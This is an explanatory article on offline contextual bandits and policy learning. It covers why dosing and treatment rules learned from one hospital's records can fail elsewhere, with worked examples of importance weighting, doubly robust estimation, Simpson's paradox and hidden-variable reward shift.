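# Environmental shift in offline contextual bandits: why policies learned from i.i.d. data fail in new hospitals and other changed settings

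## What is an offline contextual bandit, and what does the i.i.d. assumption promise?

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker sees some information about a case, picks one action, and then learns the result of that action alone. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it. In the offline version, the decision-maker cannot experiment and must use a fixed file of past cases, actions and results to find a better rule for choosing actions. Hospitals, advertisers and public agencies own many such files, and statisticians, economists and computer scientists have developed a detailed theory of how to learn from them. Most of that theory assumes that the new rule will be used under the same conditions that produced the file. Environmental shift is any departure from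 this assumption, as when a hospital adopts a dosing rule learned from another hospital's records.

Suppose a hospital must decide whether to give a drug to each patient with a certain infection. The context, X, is what the staff know before deciding, such as the patient's age, laboratory values and history. The action, A, is the decision. The reward, R, is the measured result, say 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) uses health care and Internet advertising as examples. Both have the same difficulty, which in the hospital is that the staff never see how a patient would have fared under the treatment they didn't choose. A policy, π(a | x), gives the probability of each action a for each context x. The logging policy, π₀, is the one that produced the recorded actions. In a hospital, it consists of the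 clinicians' habits, so nobody may ever have written it down.

The model covers one decision per case and assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect the next patient's context. Adjusting the same patient's drip hour by hour therefore falls outside the model and belongs to the wider field of reinforcement learning.

In online learning, the hospital would vary its treatments, observe the results and adjust. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, give practical reasons why this is often impossible. Medical guidelines may need peer review before they change, and staff may need retraining each time they do. Where treatment effects are small and outcomes noisy, a large archive may also be more informative than any experiment the hospital could feasibly run. But a hospital learning from an archive cannot choose which treatments were tried. It cannot simply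 replay an online algorithm on old records, because the algorithm will eventually pick an action that the clinicians did not take, and the records contain no outcome for that action.

### The value of a policy that nobody has used

The value of a policy, V(π), is the expected reward when the hospital follows it. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, write the distribution behind that expectation as a product of three factors:

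p(x) · π(a | x) · p(r | x, a)

The first factor describes which patients arrive, the second how the policy treats them, and the third how patients with context x respond to action a. The regret of a learned policy π̂ is the value of the best policy in a permitted class Π minus V(π̂). For instance, Π may contain only short decision trees, because clinicians want a rule they can read, or only rules that stay within a budget.

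Estimating V(π) from records made under π₀ is the central technical task, and there are three standard ways to do it. The direct method fits a reward model r̂(x, a), a prediction of the reward for each context and action, and averages the predictions over the actions that π would choose. With r̂(x, π) for that average, the estimate from n records is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ r̂(Xᵢ, π)

The estimate is only as good as the model. Dudík and colleagues point out that the model is fitted without regard to π, so it may be accurate for treatments π would never give and poor for those π would give.

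Importance weighting does without a reward model. Each recorded reward receives the weight wᵢ = π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ), the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ

Suppose the hospital has records of 100 patients, each of whom had a 0.2 probability of receiving the drug. Clinicians treated 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 recovered. To estimate the recovery rate if everyone received the drug, we give each untreated patient a weight of 0 and each treated patient a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so that each treated patient represents five similar patients. The estimated recovery rate is 12 × 5 / 100 = 0.6.

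A plain average over the treated patients gives the same figure, 12/20, because everyone had the same chance of treatment. In practice, clinicians rarely give every patient the same chance. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients are severe cases, each treated with probability 0.32, and 50 are mild cases, each treated with probability 0.08. The clinicians treat 16 severe patients, of whom 8 recover, and 4 mild patients, who all recover. The plain average is still 12/20, but the weighted estimate is (8/0.32 + 4/0.08)/100 = 0.75. This is correct for a population split equally between the two groups, since treatment cures half of the severe cases and all of the mild ones. The weakness of the weighted estimate is that one patient's outcome can change it a lot. Each treated mild patient counts for 12.5 people, so if one of the four had not recovered, the estimate would have dropped to 0.625.

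The doubly robust estimator starts from the reward model and uses the weights to correct its errors:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( r̂(Xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (Rᵢ − r̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) )

The doubly robust estimate is correct if either the reward model or the treatment probability is correct. In the first version of the example, the model might wrongly predict a recovery rate of 0.5 under treatment. Twelve treated patients did better than predicted by 0.5 and eight did worse by 0.5, a net surplus of 2. Multiplying this by the weight of 5 and dividing by 100 patients adds 0.1 to the prediction, so the estimate is again 0.6. If instead the model correctly predicts 0.6 but the analyst wrongly believes that the probability of treatment was 0.4, importance weighting alone would give 0.3. The doubly robust estimate stays at 0.6 because the surpluses and deficits cancel.

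In practice, the reward model and the logging probabilities are both usually somewhat wrong. The formula still helps, because its error depends on the product of their errors. Zhou and colleagues show that if both estimates approach the truth only at the rate n^(−1/4), a doubly robust learner still reaches regret of order 1/√n, whereas their bound for plain importance weighting with estimated probabilities stays at n^(−1/4). Their procedure fits the two models on one part of the data and scores patients in another, so no patient's outcome influences their own prediction. Researchers are still developing these estimators. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, propose a variant of importance weighting that outperformed strong baselines in their tests, particularly when the model of the logging policy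 was wrong.

### What the records must satisfy

All of this depends on conditions that do not appear in the formulas. One, called unconfoundedness, is that the file records everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result. If doctors gave the drug more often to patients who looked ill in ways the chart omits, treated patients would do badly for reasons unrelated to the drug, and reweighting by recorded context would not correct this. Liao and colleagues give an example from driving, where unrecorded road or weather conditions may affect both the driver's decision to brake and the probability of an accident.

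Evaluating a policy π without bias also requires coverage, or overlap, which means that the logging policy must have had some chance of taking each action in every context where π might take it. Learning theory usually assumes a stronger condition, that every action has probability at least η > 0 in every context, so that any candidate policy can be evaluated. A randomised trial satisfies both coverage and unconfoundedness by design, but hospital records may satisfy neither. Performance degrades gradually as coverage weakens. In a synthetic experiment in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025), every offline method did worse as the minimum probability fell, including the paper's own method, which held up best.

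The last condition is that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that one patient's characteristics and responses carry no information about another's. Identically distributed means that all patients come from the same p(x) and respond according to the same p(r | x, a). Zhou and colleagues assume "a fixed underlying data-generating distribution", and Dudík and colleagues also assume that the distribution over rewards does not change over time.

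The i.i.d. condition applies to the patients and how they respond, not to how doctors choose treatments. Dudík and colleagues let the logging policy change from one round to the next in response to earlier results. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) likewise applies the i.i.d. assumption to each person's features together with their outcomes under every possible treatment, including the outcomes that nobody observes. A hospital's data can therefore satisfy the condition even if its prescribing habits drifted over ten years, but not if its patients changed over that time.

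### The regret guarantee and its reach

Under these conditions regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews the result that set the pattern, by the economists Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov, for two actions and known logging probabilities. The expected regret of their method is at most

C · (M/η) · √(v/n)

where C is a universal constant, M the range of the reward, η the coverage floor and v the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the policy class, a measure of how flexible its rules are. They also proved a lower bound of order M√(v/n), so no other method can improve on the rate in the worst case. Athey and Wager, in *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), obtained the same rate with doubly robust scores when the analyst has to estimate the logging probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues extended it to more than two actions.

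Quadrupling the number of records halves the bound. Coverage has a larger effect: if the rarest treatment had probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, the bound would be ten times as large, and it would take a hundred times as many records to make up the difference. The bounds describe how fast regret shrinks as records are added, but they are poor guides to the regret of any particular policy. The bound in Zhou and colleagues contains the term 435.2√(V/n), where V is the variance in comparing two policies and n is the number of records. With V equal to 1, a hospital would need more than 189,000 records before the bound fell below 1, the largest regret possible when the reward is 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. Zhou and colleagues note that the constants could be tightened.

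A more serious limit is that both values in the definition of regret are expectations under the distribution that produced the data. Opocher notes that the mainstream theory implicitly assumes the sample comes from the same population that will receive the policy. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, writes that guarantees based on this assumption "cannot certify performance under deployment-time distributional shift". Mandal's examples are welfare programmes designed in one set of counties and run in others, and clinical rules transferred from one patient population to another.

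More data from the original hospital do not help with this. Let V₁ and V₂ be the policy values in hospitals 1 and 2, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for each. As records from hospital 1 accumulate, a policy learned from them approaches the performance of π₁ there. But even if the learned policy becomes π₁ itself, its regret in hospital 2 is V₂(π₂) − V₂(π₁), which does not depend on the number of records, n. This gap is zero if π₁ is also the best policy in hospital 2, but the i.i.d. theory does not show that it is.

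### A new policy is not a new hospital

Two quite different changes go by the name of distribution shift. In work on offline learning the phrase often refers to the mismatch between the logging policy and the policy under evaluation. That mismatch is the whole reason for importance weighting, and the methods above handle it, given coverage. A change of environment is another matter, and the factorisation makes the difference plain. When the hospital replaces π₀ by π and nothing else changes, the ratio of the new distribution to the old one is

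p(x) π(a | x) p(r | x, a) / ( p(x) π₀(a | x) p(r | x, a) ) = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

The patients and their responses cancel, which is why an analyst can compute the weight without knowing either. If the policy moves to a hospital with its own distributions p′(x) and p′(r | x, a), the correct weight becomes

( p′(x) / p(x) ) · ( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) · ( p′(r | x, a) / p(r | x, a) )

The standard estimators calculate the middle ratio and set the outer two to 1. Records from the first hospital contain no information about the numerators of the outer two. In the example with severe and mild cases, the estimated recovery rate of 0.75 under universal treatment is correct for the hospital it came from. If 90 per cent of patients at another hospital were severe cases, and each group responded as before, the rate there would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

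When training records come from several hospitals, the shift is already present in the training data. The patients may still be independent of one another, but their distribution differs between hospitals. *Federated Offline Policy Learning* (Carranza and Athey, 2023) gives each hospital its own data-generating distribution and logging policy, and defines two kinds of regret. Local regret compares policies on one hospital's patients, and global regret compares them on a mixture of all hospitals in stated proportions.

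The i.i.d. assumption holds again for the mixture, in which each record comes from drawing a hospital at random and then a patient from that hospital. The usual theory then applies, but its guarantee covers global regret, which is averaged over the mixture, rather than regret in each hospital. *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources* (Carranza and Athey, 2024) notes that a policy trained on the merged data may do well on the mixture and fail entirely in one of the hospitals that contributed to it. The paper adds that earlier work on data from several logging policies assumed the same population and environment throughout, so that work accounted for differences between doctors but not between patients. Merging can also break unconfoundedness. If hospitals differ both in how readily they prescribe the drug and in how well their patients do, and the merged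 file omits the hospital's name, then the hospital is an unrecorded common cause of treatment and outcome.

To reason about which parts of the process differ between hospitals and which do not, researchers use structural causal models. Such a model consists of one equation for each variable, which generates it from its direct causes and a random disturbance. An analyst can replace one equation, to represent an intervention or a change of setting, and leave the others as they were. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, apply the idea to offline bandits. They write e for the environment, U for factors that affect the reward but that nobody records, and ε for the disturbances, which are independent of one another:

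- U := s_e(X, U, ε_U) generates the hidden factors.
- X := h_e(X, U, ε_X) generates the recorded context.
- A := g_π(X, ε_A) generates the action, from the recorded context only.
- R := f(X, U, A, ε_R) generates the reward.

X and U each stand for several variables, which may depend on one another as long as none is among its own causes. The subscripts mark the equations that can change. A new policy alters the equation for A, and a new hospital alters those for U and X. The classical setting, which Saengkyongam and colleagues call the equal distribution assumption, is the special case in which s and h are the same everywhere. The reward equation has no subscript, so two patients with the same X, U and A have the same chance of recovery, even in different hospitals. This is a substantial restriction. A difference in nursing quality, for example, fits the model only if it counts as part of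 X or U.

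## Which differences between hospitals make a learned policy go wrong?

With a subscript for the hospital, the records of hospital e follow the distribution

p_e(x) · π_e(a | x) · p_e(r | x, a)

Two hospitals can differ in which patients arrive, in how their clinicians prescribe, and in how patients with the same record respond to the same treatment. Under context shift, the distribution of patient records, p_e(x), differs between hospitals, but the distribution of responses given record and treatment, p_e(r | x, a), stays the same. Under reward shift, p_e(r | x, a) differs.

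Some of these differences are easier to correct for than others. Importance weighting already includes the policy ratio, π(a | x)/π_e(a | x). Estimating the context ratio, p′(x)/p(x), requires a sample of patients from the new hospital but not their outcomes. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, note that such samples are often available, whereas the reward ratio remains unknown until someone observes outcomes in the new setting.

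The factorisation also assumes that X and A mean the same thing everywhere. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates the true state of a case from the mechanism that records it, and the policy on paper from the actions that people or machines carry out. Both distinctions matter in a hospital. For example, if clinicians override a recommendation or the pharmacy rounds the dose, patients do not receive the policy that the analyst evaluated. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped had tested a change in how states are recorded or how actions are carried out. In the benchmarks they reviewed and in their own experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which component changed, so success under one shift is weak evidence of success under another.

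### Different patients

Suppose a policy moves from a hospital with mostly young patients to one with mostly old patients, and patients with the same record respond to treatment as before. The policy's value will usually change, as in the earlier example where the recovery rate under universal treatment fell from 0.75 to 0.55. But the best policy stays the same if the policy class is unrestricted, because it can then choose the action with the highest expected reward for each record separately. Having more 80-year-olds makes their outcomes count more toward the policy's value, but doesn't change which treatment is best for them.

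Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a short proof for two actions. Let C(x) be the expected benefit of treating a patient with context x, and let d(x) be +1 if the rule treats that patient and −1 if it does not. With w(x) = p′(x)/p(x), the value of the rule in the new hospital is, up to constants that do not depend on the rule,

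E[ w(X) · C(X) · d(X) ]

where the expectation is over the original hospital's patients. This cannot exceed E[ w(X) · |C(X)| ], and a rule that treats exactly when C(x) is positive reaches that maximum whatever w is.

The argument assumes that the hospital wants the highest average reward. If it wanted the highest median outcome across all its patients, the best policy could change with the patient mix, as *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2021) points out. The median depends on the ranking of all patients' outcomes, so the best decision for one kind of patient depends on the outcomes of the others.

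Even when the goal is the best average outcome, the analyst has to find the best policy from data. A hospital that rarely admits anyone over 85 has few records from which to learn how to treat such patients. Mistakes in treating them have little effect on its average outcome, but could greatly worsen the average at a geriatric hospital. If patients over 85 make up 1 per cent of the original population and 20 per cent of the new one, a reweighted analysis must give each of their records a weight of 20. If the original hospital has no such patients, reweighting cannot help.

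Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, deal with thin coverage by making the reward model more cautious. They compare how common each combination of context and action is in the logged data with how common it will be under the new policy and population. Where the logged data are relatively sparse, the model's prediction moves towards a default that the analyst chose in advance. Their estimators beat the baselines in 72 per cent of the test conditions that allowed the context distribution to shift. The default limits extrapolation, but it is still an assumption about patients who were rare in the original hospital's data.

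Context shift does more damage when the policy class is narrow. Suppose a treatment changes the reward by +1 for young patients and by −2 for old ones, and the hospital must treat everyone or nobody. If 80 per cent of patients are young, treating everyone gains 0.4 per patient (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If only 40 per cent are young, it loses 0.8 per patient (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8). Treating nobody becomes the better choice when the share of young patients falls below two-thirds, even though nobody's response to the treatment has changed. A policy that could use age would treat only the young and do well in both populations.

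Less crude restrictions can have the same effect. Mo and colleagues simulated a treatment whose benefit changed sign along a cubic curve, and required the rule to divide patients with a straight line. The best line for the training patients scored 0.998 on them. After a shift in the patients' average characteristics, the same line scored 0.293, while the best line for the new patients scored 5.310, a shortfall of 94 per cent. They designed the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how large the loss usually is. When the number of treatments is limited, whether to treat one patient also depends on who else arrives, because the treatments should go to those who would benefit most.

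A restriction does no such harm if the permitted class contains the best unrestricted rule. *Efficient and robust transfer learning of optimal individualized treatment regimes* (2023) proves that standard methods then still converge to that rule under context shift, although their estimate of its value is wrong for the new population. A hospital that adopts the rule could therefore badly misjudge how many patients it will help.

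### Different prescribing habits

When clinicians treat sicker patients more often, as in the earlier example of severe and mild cases, simple comparisons of treated and untreated patients mislead. In *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock*, 1,294 of 5,322 patients received a corticosteroid early. Of those 1,294 patients, 45.7 per cent died in hospital, compared with 32.5 per cent of the others. But the treated patients were sicker on average and needed higher doses of the drugs that maintain blood pressure, so the difference in mortality does not show that corticosteroids did harm.

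Given unconfoundedness, importance weighting can handle two hospitals with very different treatment habits, as long as the analyst uses each hospital's own treatment probabilities. If the analyst merges the data without recording which hospital each patient came from, the comparison between treated and untreated patients can reverse. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, and a treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 5 percentage points in both. Hospital 1 has healthier patients and treats 90 per cent of them, while hospital 2 treats only 10 per cent. Most treated patients then come from the hospital with healthier patients, so the treatment can appear to help in the merged data.

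| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 675 of 900 (75%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Hospital 2 | 35 of 100 (35%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Merged file | 710 of 1,000 (71%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |

The treatment is worse in each hospital but looks much better in the merged file, because most treated patients came from the hospital where patients tend to recover anyway. Weighting does not help if the analyst estimates the treatment probability from the merged file. Half of all patients received the treatment, so every record gets a weight of 2 and the estimates are again 0.71 and 0.44. With each hospital's own probabilities, the estimated recovery rate is

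- (675/0.9 + 35/0.1) / 2,000 = 0.55 if everyone receives the treatment;
- (80/0.1 + 360/0.9) / 2,000 = 0.60 if nobody does.

These are the correct figures for the two hospitals combined, and they restore the 5-point disadvantage.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) uses a well-known case in which doctors treated kidney stones by open surgery or a small puncture. Small stones had higher cure rates under either treatment, so stone size distorted the overall comparison. Weighting by the recorded treatment probabilities leads to the correct choice, surgery.

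Even merging randomised trials can mislead if the trials assign different shares of patients to treatment. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, found that simply pooling all the trials in a meta-analysis of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone reversed its apparent effect on heart attacks. They then screened 157 other meta-analyses and found reversals in nine, none of them statistically significant. This low rate is only limited reassurance about routine records, because nothing keeps the share of treated patients similar across hospitals.

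Estimating treatment probabilities separately for each hospital does not help when unconfoundedness fails within a hospital. Liao and colleagues mention patients who move to comfort care near the end of life. If the records omit that decision, a learned policy may withdraw treatment from patients who could have recovered.

### Different responses from patients with the same record

Reward shift can reverse which action is best for patients with identical records. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with a certain record recover without a drug in both hospitals. With the drug, 70 per cent recover in hospital 1 but only 50 per cent in hospital 2, so hospital 1 should give these patients the drug and hospital 2 should not. Reweighting hospital 1's records by context cannot reveal this difference, because the patients have the same context in both hospitals.

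Unrecorded factors are one source of such differences. For example, the drug might cure 90 per cent of people with a certain gene variant and 50 per cent of everyone else. The figures above would then arise if half of these patients carried the variant in hospital 1 and none did in hospital 2. The biology is the same in both hospitals, so this case fits the model of Saengkyongam and colleagues, in which the equation for the reward never changes.

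Hospitals may also give different treatments under the same name. *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (Bateni, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists dosing schedules, patients' adherence and follow-up among the things that can vary. Even "usual care" can differ greatly between hospitals. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a dataset in which pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often than other pneumonia patients, because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care. A hospital without spare intensive-care beds could not expect the same result from admitting patients with both conditions.

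Outcomes may differ because hospitals define or measure them differently. Lasko and colleagues report that a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, performed worse at a new site partly because researchers there defined sepsis more carefully. The choice of outcome can also change which treatment looks better. In the corticosteroid study, treated patients died more often but had slightly shorter hospital stays, so a raw comparison favours corticosteroids if the reward is early discharge but not if it is survival.

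Finally, the same recorded context may mean different things in different hospitals. Laboratories report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in different units, and 1 milligram per decilitre equals about 88 micromoles per litre. A rule that reduces a dose when creatinine exceeds 1.5 would reduce it for almost everyone in a hospital that uses micromoles per litre. A subtler difference is in who gets tested. Where doctors order a test only if they are worried, an abnormal result comes from a different group of patients than it does where everyone has the test. Such differences change both p_e(x) and p_e(r | x, a), so an analyst who sees only the change in recorded contexts may mistake them for context shift.

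Not every reward shift changes the best action. If better nursing raised recovery by 10 percentage points both with and without the drug, the drug would keep its advantage. Mo and colleagues observe that their method needs only the treatment effect to stay the same, and that it can remain useful if the effect changes in size but keeps its sign for every context. Treatment-specific differences, such as a new dosing schedule, are the more obvious way to reverse that sign, but a general improvement in care can also reverse it if it mainly helps patients who would otherwise have needed the drug.

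Measured context shift did not fully explain why results differed between sites in two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined 680 studies from these projects and used the results at one site to construct prediction intervals for the estimate at another. The intervals missed that estimate too often, even after adjustment for recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which such characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the discrepancies between sites.

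*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found similar evidence in hospital data. Models usually predicted less well at other hospitals, and correcting for context shift helped little. The study tested predictions, which can get worse even when the best treatment stays the same.

Jin and colleagues found that the remaining shift, in outcomes given the recorded characteristics, was often smaller on a standardised scale than the shift in the characteristics themselves. They caution that this pattern may not hold beyond similar projects, where every site tries to follow the same protocol. Hospitals don't try to follow a shared protocol, so reward shift between them could well be larger.

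### When merging the records is enough

Saengkyongam and colleagues show that an analyst can pool the data from all hospitals, ignore where each record came from, and still learn the best policy for hospitals that contributed no data, if the recorded context explains all of the environment's influence on the reward. Two patients with the same context and treatment then have the same distribution of rewards at every hospital, so there is context shift but no reward shift. The result applies when the policy class is unrestricted and policies are judged by their worst-case value, which is the lowest value a policy has in any of the environments under consideration.

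The proof extends the earlier argument about context shift. Let Q_e(x, a) be the expected reward in hospital e for patients with context x who receive action a.

1. Under the condition, Q_e(x, a) is the same function Q(x, a) in every hospital. The average of Q_e over the hospitals in the data is therefore also Q.
2. Let π* choose an action with the highest Q(x, a) for each context. Any other policy π has expected reward Σₐ π(a | x) Q(x, a) in that context. This is a weighted average of the values of Q(x, a), so it cannot exceed the largest of them.
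3. Averaging over the patients of hospital e gives V_e(π) ≤ V_e(π*). This holds for every e.
4. Since π* is at least as good as π in each hospital, its lowest value across hospitals is at least as high as the lowest value of π.

The third step shows that π* is the best policy in each hospital separately, which is more than the conclusion requires. Protecting patients in one hospital therefore doesn't mean accepting worse performance in another.

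A second result limits the loss from estimation error. If the estimate of Q(x, a) is within c of the truth for every context and action, a policy that maximises the estimate loses at most 2c in any hospital, so the loss disappears as the estimate improves. Estimating Q accurately for every context requires enough coverage, and Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that every context can occur in every environment. Under that assumption, one hospital's records would suffice in principle, but merging records from several hospitals provides more data. *Meta-analysis of individualized treatment rules via sign-coherency* (2022) describes the choice in practice. A merged model makes the best use of the data when sites are alike, while separate models allow for differences but may have too few patients to learn from.

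The two-hospital example with the harmful treatment violates the condition because patients with the same (empty) record recover at different rates at the two hospitals. If hospital 2's patients did worse only because they were more severely ill, recording severity would fix the analysis. The analyst could compare patients of equal severity and find the 5-point disadvantage without knowing which hospital treated them. The record can still omit some factors that affect recovery. For example, a hidden gene would do no harm if it were equally common everywhere and unrelated to the recorded context. The condition fails when the hidden factor's frequency among patients with the same record varies between hospitals.

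Narrow policy classes remain a problem even when the condition holds. In the earlier example, the treatment helps the young and harms the old. If the hospital with 80 per cent young patients supplies three-quarters of the merged file, the file is 70 per cent young, and treating everyone appears to gain 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 per patient. An analyst who must treat all or none would therefore treat all. The other hospital would then lose 0.8 per patient, so treating nobody has the better worst case.

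The result shows that ordinary policy learning is enough when the recorded context accounts for the differences in reward between hospitals. A change of environment therefore does not always require special causal methods, such as a search for relationships that stay the same across hospitals. Causal assumptions are still necessary, because the analyst must have reason to believe that the records capture why doctors chose each treatment and why outcomes differ between hospitals. Data from several hospitals can be evidence against the assumption about outcomes, but they cannot establish it for an unobserved hospital.

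Saengkyongam and colleagues found a case in which their causal method, which searches for stable relationships, did not increase reward. They used records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely, and divided the 21 research groups that had collected the data into four clusters to represent continents. They trained policies on three clusters and tested them on the fourth. When the recorded variables included two genetic factors, ordinary policy learning performed about as well as the causal method. They concluded that the test clusters may not have differed much from the training clusters.

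## How can a hidden variable make a good policy harmful elsewhere?

Ordinary policy learning held up in the warfarin study when the records included two relevant genetic factors. Saengkyongam and colleagues also give a small artificial example in which the relevant factor is missing from the records, and the best policy for one hospital does harm in another. It has one hidden variable, U, and two recorded ones, X₁ and X₂:

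- U := ε_U
- X₁ := g · U + ε₁
- X₂ := m + ε₂
- R := b₀ · X₂ + U + ε_R under action 0, and b₁ · X₂ − U + ε_R under action 1

Each ε is random noise with mean zero. Only g and m differ between hospitals.

In a clinical example, action 0 could be a high dose of a drug and action 1 a low dose. U is how fast a patient's body clears the drug, compared with the average. Fast clearers do well on the high dose and badly on the low one, while slow clearers do the opposite. Nobody measures U, but the data include X₁, a score based on genetic markers near the gene responsible for clearance speed. X₂ could be body weight. Average weight, m, varies between hospitals, but weight has the same effect on the reward everywhere, so a policy that used X₂ alone would avoid the problem described below.

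The marker score is useful only for predicting U, since it has no effect on the reward. Its relationship to U depends on the hospital. Patients with high scores tend to clear the drug quickly where g = 1 and slowly where g = −1.

Genetics offers some evidence that such reversals happen. *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* explains that a marker associated with a trait often has no effect on it, but tends to occur together with a nearby variant that does, and the strength of this link can differ between groups of people. One meta-analysis, *Opposite Associations between Individual KIAA0319 Polymorphisms and Developmental Dyslexia Risk across Populations*, found that the same marker had opposite associations with dyslexia in European and Asian samples. Geneticists call this a flip-flop, but *The interaction between cannabis use and the Val158Met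 polymorphism* mentions a debate over whether flip-flops exist, and its main analysis assumed no flip-flop. Some opposite findings may be due to chance.

### The value of the learned rule

Suppose the X₂ terms are zero and every noise term is standard normal. In hospital 1, where g = 1, patients with marker score x have an average U of x/2. An analyst with plenty of records from this hospital will therefore find that their expected reward is x/2 on the high dose and −x/2 on the low dose. The best policy there gives the high dose when X₁ is positive and the low dose when it is negative.

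The value of this rule in a hospital with any other g follows in four steps.

1. Among patients with score x, the average of U is g · x / (g² + 1). This is the covariance of U and X₁, which is g, divided by the variance of X₁, which is g² + 1, and multiplied by x.
2. The reward is U plus noise when x is positive and −U plus noise when x is negative. The expected reward for patients with score x is therefore g · |x| / (g² + 1).
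3. X₁ has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(g² + 1), so the average of |X₁| is √(2/π) · √(g² + 1).
4. Combining the last two steps gives V(g) = √(2/π) · g / √(g² + 1).

| g in the hospital | Average U at score x | Value of the rule | Patients who get the better dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4x | 0.714 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.5x | 0.564 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −0.5x | −0.564 | 25% |

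A policy that ignores the marker score, such as giving everyone the high dose, has a value of 0 in every hospital because the gains of fast clearers cancel the losses of slow ones. Where g = −1, the learned rule has a value of −0.564, so it is worse than ignoring the score. The best policy there does the opposite of the learned rule and has a value of 0.564, so the learned rule's regret is 1.128.

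The drug works the same way in both hospitals, and fast clearing is equally common in both, unlike the gene variant in the earlier example. Only the relation between the hidden factor and the recorded one differs, and that is enough to produce reward shift.

A policy can do harm even without a complete reversal. Suppose the high dose also has side effects that lower the reward by 1. Hospital 1 should then give it only to patients whose score is above 1, which gains 0.20 per patient compared with giving everyone the low dose. At a hospital where g = 0, the score contains no information about U. The same rule would give the high dose to the 16 per cent of patients with scores above 1, and the hospital would lose 0.16 per patient.

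Clues of this kind are common in medical records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in a class for severe illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class. The amount of testing is therefore a clue to how ill someone is, but it would be a much weaker clue in a hospital that tested everyone on a fixed schedule.

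*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives an example with aspirin. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, so aspirin use can be a sign of unrecorded smoking, and hence of a higher risk of lung cancer. How strong a sign it is depends on local prescribing habits. A diagnostic model that relied on it could systematically misclassify aspirin users at a hospital with different habits.

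Lasko and colleagues doubt that any recorded clinical variable could be stable across sites, since local practice affects what staff measure, when and how. They also know of no experiment measuring how much these differences contribute to failures at new sites, compared with avoidable errors such as overfitting. It is therefore much less certain how often the mechanism matters, although the mechanism itself is well understood.

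### Why more evidence from similar hospitals does not help

As with any change of hospital, more records from hospital 1 would not reduce the rule's regret of 1.128 where g = −1.

Testing the rule on new patients from hospital 1 would not reveal the problem either. With 10,000 such patients, the estimated value would be about 0.564 with a margin of error of 0.025, which is accurate for hospital 1.

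Comparing the two hospitals' patients would not help either. The marker score has mean zero and variance 2 at both, so the context ratio from the previous section equals 1 for every patient and reweighting changes nothing. Each dose's average outcome is also zero at both hospitals. The difference appears only in data that link scores, doses and outcomes at the new hospital.

Randomising treatment at hospital 1 would not change the learned rule, because the logging policy in the example depends only on the recorded context, so unconfoundedness already holds. A trial there would confirm that the high dose beats the low one by x for patients with score x, but the sign of this difference is reversed where g = −1.

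*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) points out that a policy learned from a well-executed randomised trial can still perform poorly if the participants differ from the people who will receive it. It mentions antidepressant trials, whose volunteers may differ from other patients, and the delay between a trial and the adoption of its results. *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation Combining Trial and Observational Data* (2023) adds that clinical trials usually exclude people with other relevant illnesses, and that bounds on a policy's losses calculated from trial data alone are guaranteed only for the trial population.

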